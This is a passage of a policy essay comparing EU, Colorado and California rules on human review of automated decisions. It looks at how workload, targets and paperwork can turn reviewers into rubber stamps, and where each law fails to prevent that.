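Article 14 names automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. The Act has no equivalent provision on outside pressure. The closest term is "support", which the Act doesn't define but which could include enough time and colleagues. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the oversight measures. A benefits office could cite that provision to defend its staffing plan, although a regulator could reply that the freedom doesn't extend to plans that make oversight unworkable.

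The Polish business site Infor.pl sides with the regulator in *Pracownik musi kontrolować AI. Sam przycisk „zatwierdź” może nie wystarczyć* ("Employees must control AI. An 'approve' button alone may not be enough"). It argues that a formal right to reject results may not be enough if an operator gets hundreds a day, has a few seconds for each and is judged mainly on speed. It adds that reviewers may stop using the right if each rejection requires several pages of reasons, affects their performance rating or leads to constant questions from superiors. The article describes the clerk's problem well, but it is commentary on the Act, and courts have yet to decide whether they agree.

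In one area, the Act makes it harder to accept a system's output than to reject it. If a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as her face, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either of them can therefore block a wrong match alone, unlike in an office where a supervisor must approve every rejection. The rule has exceptions for some police and border work, and two hurried reviewers may both confirm the same mistake.

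Public bodies must also describe their human oversight in an impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. This partly meets Green's proposal that agencies justify oversight in advance. But a public body could complete the description by stating who will review the decisions and what training they will receive, without disclosing that each reviewer has forty cases a day.

### Protection for reviewers who override

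The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 deals most directly with reviewers' fear of their employers. It applies to companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. The people who oversee these companies' automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. They must also have protection from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

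In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the directive reduces the deviation cost instead of asking the reviewer to ignore it. A manager at a delivery company breaks the rule if he dismisses a reviewer for restoring too many couriers' accounts. "Other adverse treatment" may also include a smaller bonus or a worse shift. A low grade for disagreeing with the software would be harder to defend than it was at naviHealth, where the Lokken lawsuit has to rely on the wording of an insurance contract.

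Employers could still punish slow work. If a reviewer takes six minutes on each account while her colleagues take two, and the company disciplines her for missing a speed target, it can say that it objected to her pace, not her overrides. Amber Lynch's dismissal from naviHealth, for missed goals and late documents, shows how hard it can be to separate a reviewer's pace from her overrides. A reviewer would have a stronger case if she could prove that the extra time went into checks that led to overrides.

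The directive therefore also needs its staffing rule, which requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight and evaluation. This is the only binding provision among these laws that explicitly requires enough people, but it doesn't set a number of cases per reviewer. Platforms must also have a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and must give the worker written reasons, so the paperwork is required when the reviewer accepts a proposed suspension.

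Protection depends on national legislation, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt. If a country is late, a reviewer there generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Even if adopted on time, the legislation wouldn't protect a benefits clerk, a judge or a doctor, since none of them works for a platform. It also can't protect a reviewer from voters, juries or newspapers.

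### Colorado's presumption about scores

Colorado took a different approach in Senate Bill 26-189, enacted in May 2026 to replace an AI law that had never taken effect. The new law covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance, among other things. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that it has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews. The law applies whenever an automated output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

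The state's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, shift the burden of proof to the company. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes their central provision. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. To rebut this, an employer can offer evidence that the decision-maker:

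- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out her own review
- had enough expertise in the subject

Evidence that the employer has made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

The rules include the example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because he saw the score, but he can probably rebut it if he has evidence of his review. He can't rebut it if he hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

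Time is a separate factor here, whereas the GDPR guidelines and California's privacy test refer only to what the reviewer knows, considers and may change. An employer that gives a recruiter 30 seconds per candidate will struggle to show that she had the time reasonably necessary. The employer also has a reason to keep workload records, which deployers otherwise prefer not to have.

A Colorado lender that used the pressured clerk's arrangement could still avoid the statute. It could show that she reads every file for ten minutes, has the authority and expertise to decide, and rejects four proposals a day, which is evidence on every point in the list. Yet she also accepts two proposals a day that she thinks she should reject. The output plainly affects the outcome of those two cases, so the statute should apply to them, but nothing on the list would reveal this because the rules consider only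 the time needed to review a case, not the extra time needed to reject a proposal.

Counting how often a reviewer overrides the system could also mislead. One override in a hundred proposals gives a lender some evidence that its reviewer is independent, but that override may have corrected an obvious typing error. A manager who knows about the rule could ask for a few overrides each month to put in the file.

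### What a Colorado employer has to do

The presumption determines only whether the law covers a decision. It doesn't make the decision unlawful, so a company that accepts coverage may keep its quotas. The company must tell people that it uses the tool and, if the result is bad for them, explain within 30 days what role the tool played. They can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review. According to Staney, the company must confirm that request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without AI assistance.

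For many employers, accepting coverage will be cheaper than rebutting the presumption. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a company that gets several hundred applications, ranks them by computer and mainly interviews those at the top. Suppose there are 300 applications and an independent look at each takes five minutes, or 25 hours in all. The company instead looks at only the top 30, which takes two and a half hours, and rejects the other 270 on their rank. If 5% of those 270 later ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews add about seven hours. Accepting coverage therefore saves the employer about 15 hours, not counting the notices, and about 256 rejected applicants never have a person look at their application.

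The later review is also conditional, since a company has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors as the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that has cut its qualified staff could therefore cite the shortage as a reason to refuse a review. The rules reduce this risk by requiring specific evidence for any refusal, but they don't stop a company from relying on a shortage it created.

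The law doesn't cover several important deployers. *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (Mondaq, 2026) reports the department's view that the law doesn't apply to state and local governments, so a public benefits office would be exempt. Organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are also generally exempt, including most health insurers. The law also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person and produce no influential score or recommendation. An employer might therefore replace a score with a summary, although a summary that mentions only a candidate's weaknesses can put her at the same disadvantage.

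Enforcement may be slow. Only the state's attorney general can bring cases, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

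### Employers' objections to the burden of proof

Business groups opposed the presumption throughout the drafting. The October draft applied it when a decision-maker saw an output and reached a matching decision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the tool for independent reasons. If the law treats her decision like a rubber stamp, he wrote, the employer has less reason to pay for her review.

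Crenshaw has a point that agreeing with a tool is not in itself a sign of deference, since a perfect reviewer will agree 34 times with a tool that is right in 34 of 40 cases. Under the adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, the presumption no longer depends on a match. It would therefore cover all 40 decisions, because the reviewer saw the score in each, even though the Chamber wanted to narrow the presumption.

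Someone has to bear the burden of proof, however, and the employer is better placed to do so than a rejected applicant. She can't find out how many minutes the recruiter spent on her file or what target he had that day. The employer sets those conditions and can easily record them. Those records can also help a careful recruiter show that he reviewed the file properly.

Other business groups wanted to restore the old loophole. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Colorado to presume that the law does not cover general-purpose AI tools if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output. Every reviewer described so far who could click "reject" would meet that condition, including those who had no time to use their authority.

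Byte Back (2026) shows that the department made concessions. Its August draft offered two standards for rebutting the presumption, and the department then adopted the one that companies could more easily satisfy. At the public hearing in October, people still disagreed about what evidence would prove independent judgement, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). They also disagreed about whether a review is meaningful because it is done well or because it changes the result. Quality is the better measure, because a company with an accurate tool would otherwise have to reverse correct decisions to satisfy the rule.

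Cost is a more straightforward objection. Crenshaw complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. He also objected to having to name every source of a person's data, including sources used by a vendor's own suppliers. Compliance would be a real expense, particularly for a small firm that bought its software from someone else. But if an employer saved money by giving recruiters too little time to read applications, the estimate should leave out the cost of giving them enough time, because the employer already claimed to provide that review.

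The attorney general tried to reassure companies by promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that the promise is not binding. The promise also suggests that the state will seldom pursue ordinary pressure on reviewers, because an employer that sets a tight quota to clear a backlog usually intends to save time, and each resulting error may look minor.

### Corroborating a dismissal in California

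California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, sets more detailed rules for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output. If the reviewer can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

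Unlike the clerk, who has to do paperwork to reject a recommendation, a reviewer under SB 947 has to do the work to accept one. She must find support for a proposed dismissal before acting on it, and if she runs out of time, the worker should keep his job. An overloaded reviewer then delays the employer instead of harming the worker, as long as she doesn't claim to have corroborated something she hasn't read.

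The California Legislature weakened the duty as the bill progressed. According to its summary of an early version, a reviewer had to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever an output assisted the decision. A later version required this only if the employer relied primarily on the output. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that under the bill as passed, the reviewer can corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, or with other relevant information such as personnel files and witness interviews.

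Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner breaks and he spends 45 minutes carrying boxes without it. The system records 45 idle minutes and recommends dismissal. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same 45 minutes and can say that the data support the output. She would learn about the broken scanner only if she asked the worker or his supervisor. The earlier requirement of an independent investigation would have made her much more likely to ask.

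Amazon's example shows that letting supervisors override an automated system may change little. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals automatically, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. In roughly a year, one Baltimore warehouse with some 2,500 full-time staff dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency. These figures don't show how many of the dismissals were wrong or how often supervisors intervened. If Amazon relied primarily on the system, SB 947 would at least require someone to look for corroboration before each dismissal.

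Employers may get around the word "primarily", as they could "solely", by saying that a manager's general impression mattered more than the score. The penalty is also small, at up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue over a violation. If a proper investigation costs an employer $200, skipping it saves money unless the state detects more than 40% of violations. Employers do have other reasons to comply, since they also risk bad publicity and other lawsuits over the dismissal.

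Danielle Ochs, an employers' lawyer at Ogletree Deakins quoted by SmarterArticles, still said the law has teeth, and complained of "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool". Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025 because he thought its notification requirements were unfocused. That bill required a reviewer to look at other information but, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, it did not require the reviewer to overturn a doubtful output or stop employers from relying primarily on it. The new law is therefore stricter about uncorroborated outputs, although it omits the advance notice that SB 7 would have given workers.

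### California's rule for health insurers

Another California law, SB 1120, has applied since January 2025 to health insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is unnecessary, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

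The rule requires a doctor to consider the patient's history, not just sign the decision. A doctor who approves a denial in 1.2 seconds can't have done that, so Cigna's reported practice would be hard to reconcile with the rule wherever it involved medical necessity. The ban on relying solely on group data would also make it hard to end someone's care just because similar patients went home on day 17.

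A target such as naviHealth's would be harder to catch, because it reportedly applied to the care coordinators and not to the physicians. A physician could study each file a coordinator referred to her, as SB 1120 requires, and never learn that the coordinator had a reason not to seek more days. The law regulates the final decision but not the targets set for the people who prepare it. It also doesn't cap the number of files a physician must decide. California's deadlines for insurers' decisions protect patients from waiting but leave an understaffed insurer with less time per file.

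### Which pressures each law covers

| Rule | Penalties for disagreeing | Targets | Paperwork | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | ICO guidance expects a manageable caseload |
| EU AI Act | Reviewer needs authority | Not covered | Second confirmation for biometric matches | "Support", undefined |
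| Platform Work Directive | Bans reprisals for overriding | Only if they punish overrides | Written reasons for suspending a worker | Sufficient staff, no number |
| Colorado's rules | Authority counts as evidence | Not covered | Employer must document review to rebut the presumption | Time counts as evidence |
| California SB 947 | Not covered | Not covered | Corroboration before acting on the output | Not covered |
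| California SB 1120 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Must consider the patient's history |

None of these laws limits how many cases a reviewer handles or sets a minimum time for each. None forbids employers from grading reviewers on speed, or expressly bans grading them on how often they agree with the machine. For ordinary decisions, none requires that rejecting an output be as easy as accepting it. The laws also let deployers lower a score threshold, which sends reviewers more cases, without adding staff.

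Lawmakers have a good reason not to set a single minimum review time, since it would be far too long for some checks and far too short for others. Public agencies would add that each extra minute costs taxpayers money and keeps the next claimant waiting, which is a serious objection if people can't get their benefits until a clerk has read the file.

Legislatures do limit workloads in narrower fields. California requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care, and sets different ratios for other wards. A regulator could set a limit for one kind of review, such as reviews of decisions to stop disability benefits, after measuring how long a proper check takes. The regulator would have to revise the limit whenever the software or the cases changed, and meeting it would cost money.

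A more flexible rule would require each deployer to state how long it expects a check and a rejection to take, how many errors it expects, and how many reviewers it employs. The benefits office would then have to report ten minutes for each of forty files and twenty minutes for each of six rejections. That adds up to 520 minutes of work in a 480-minute day.
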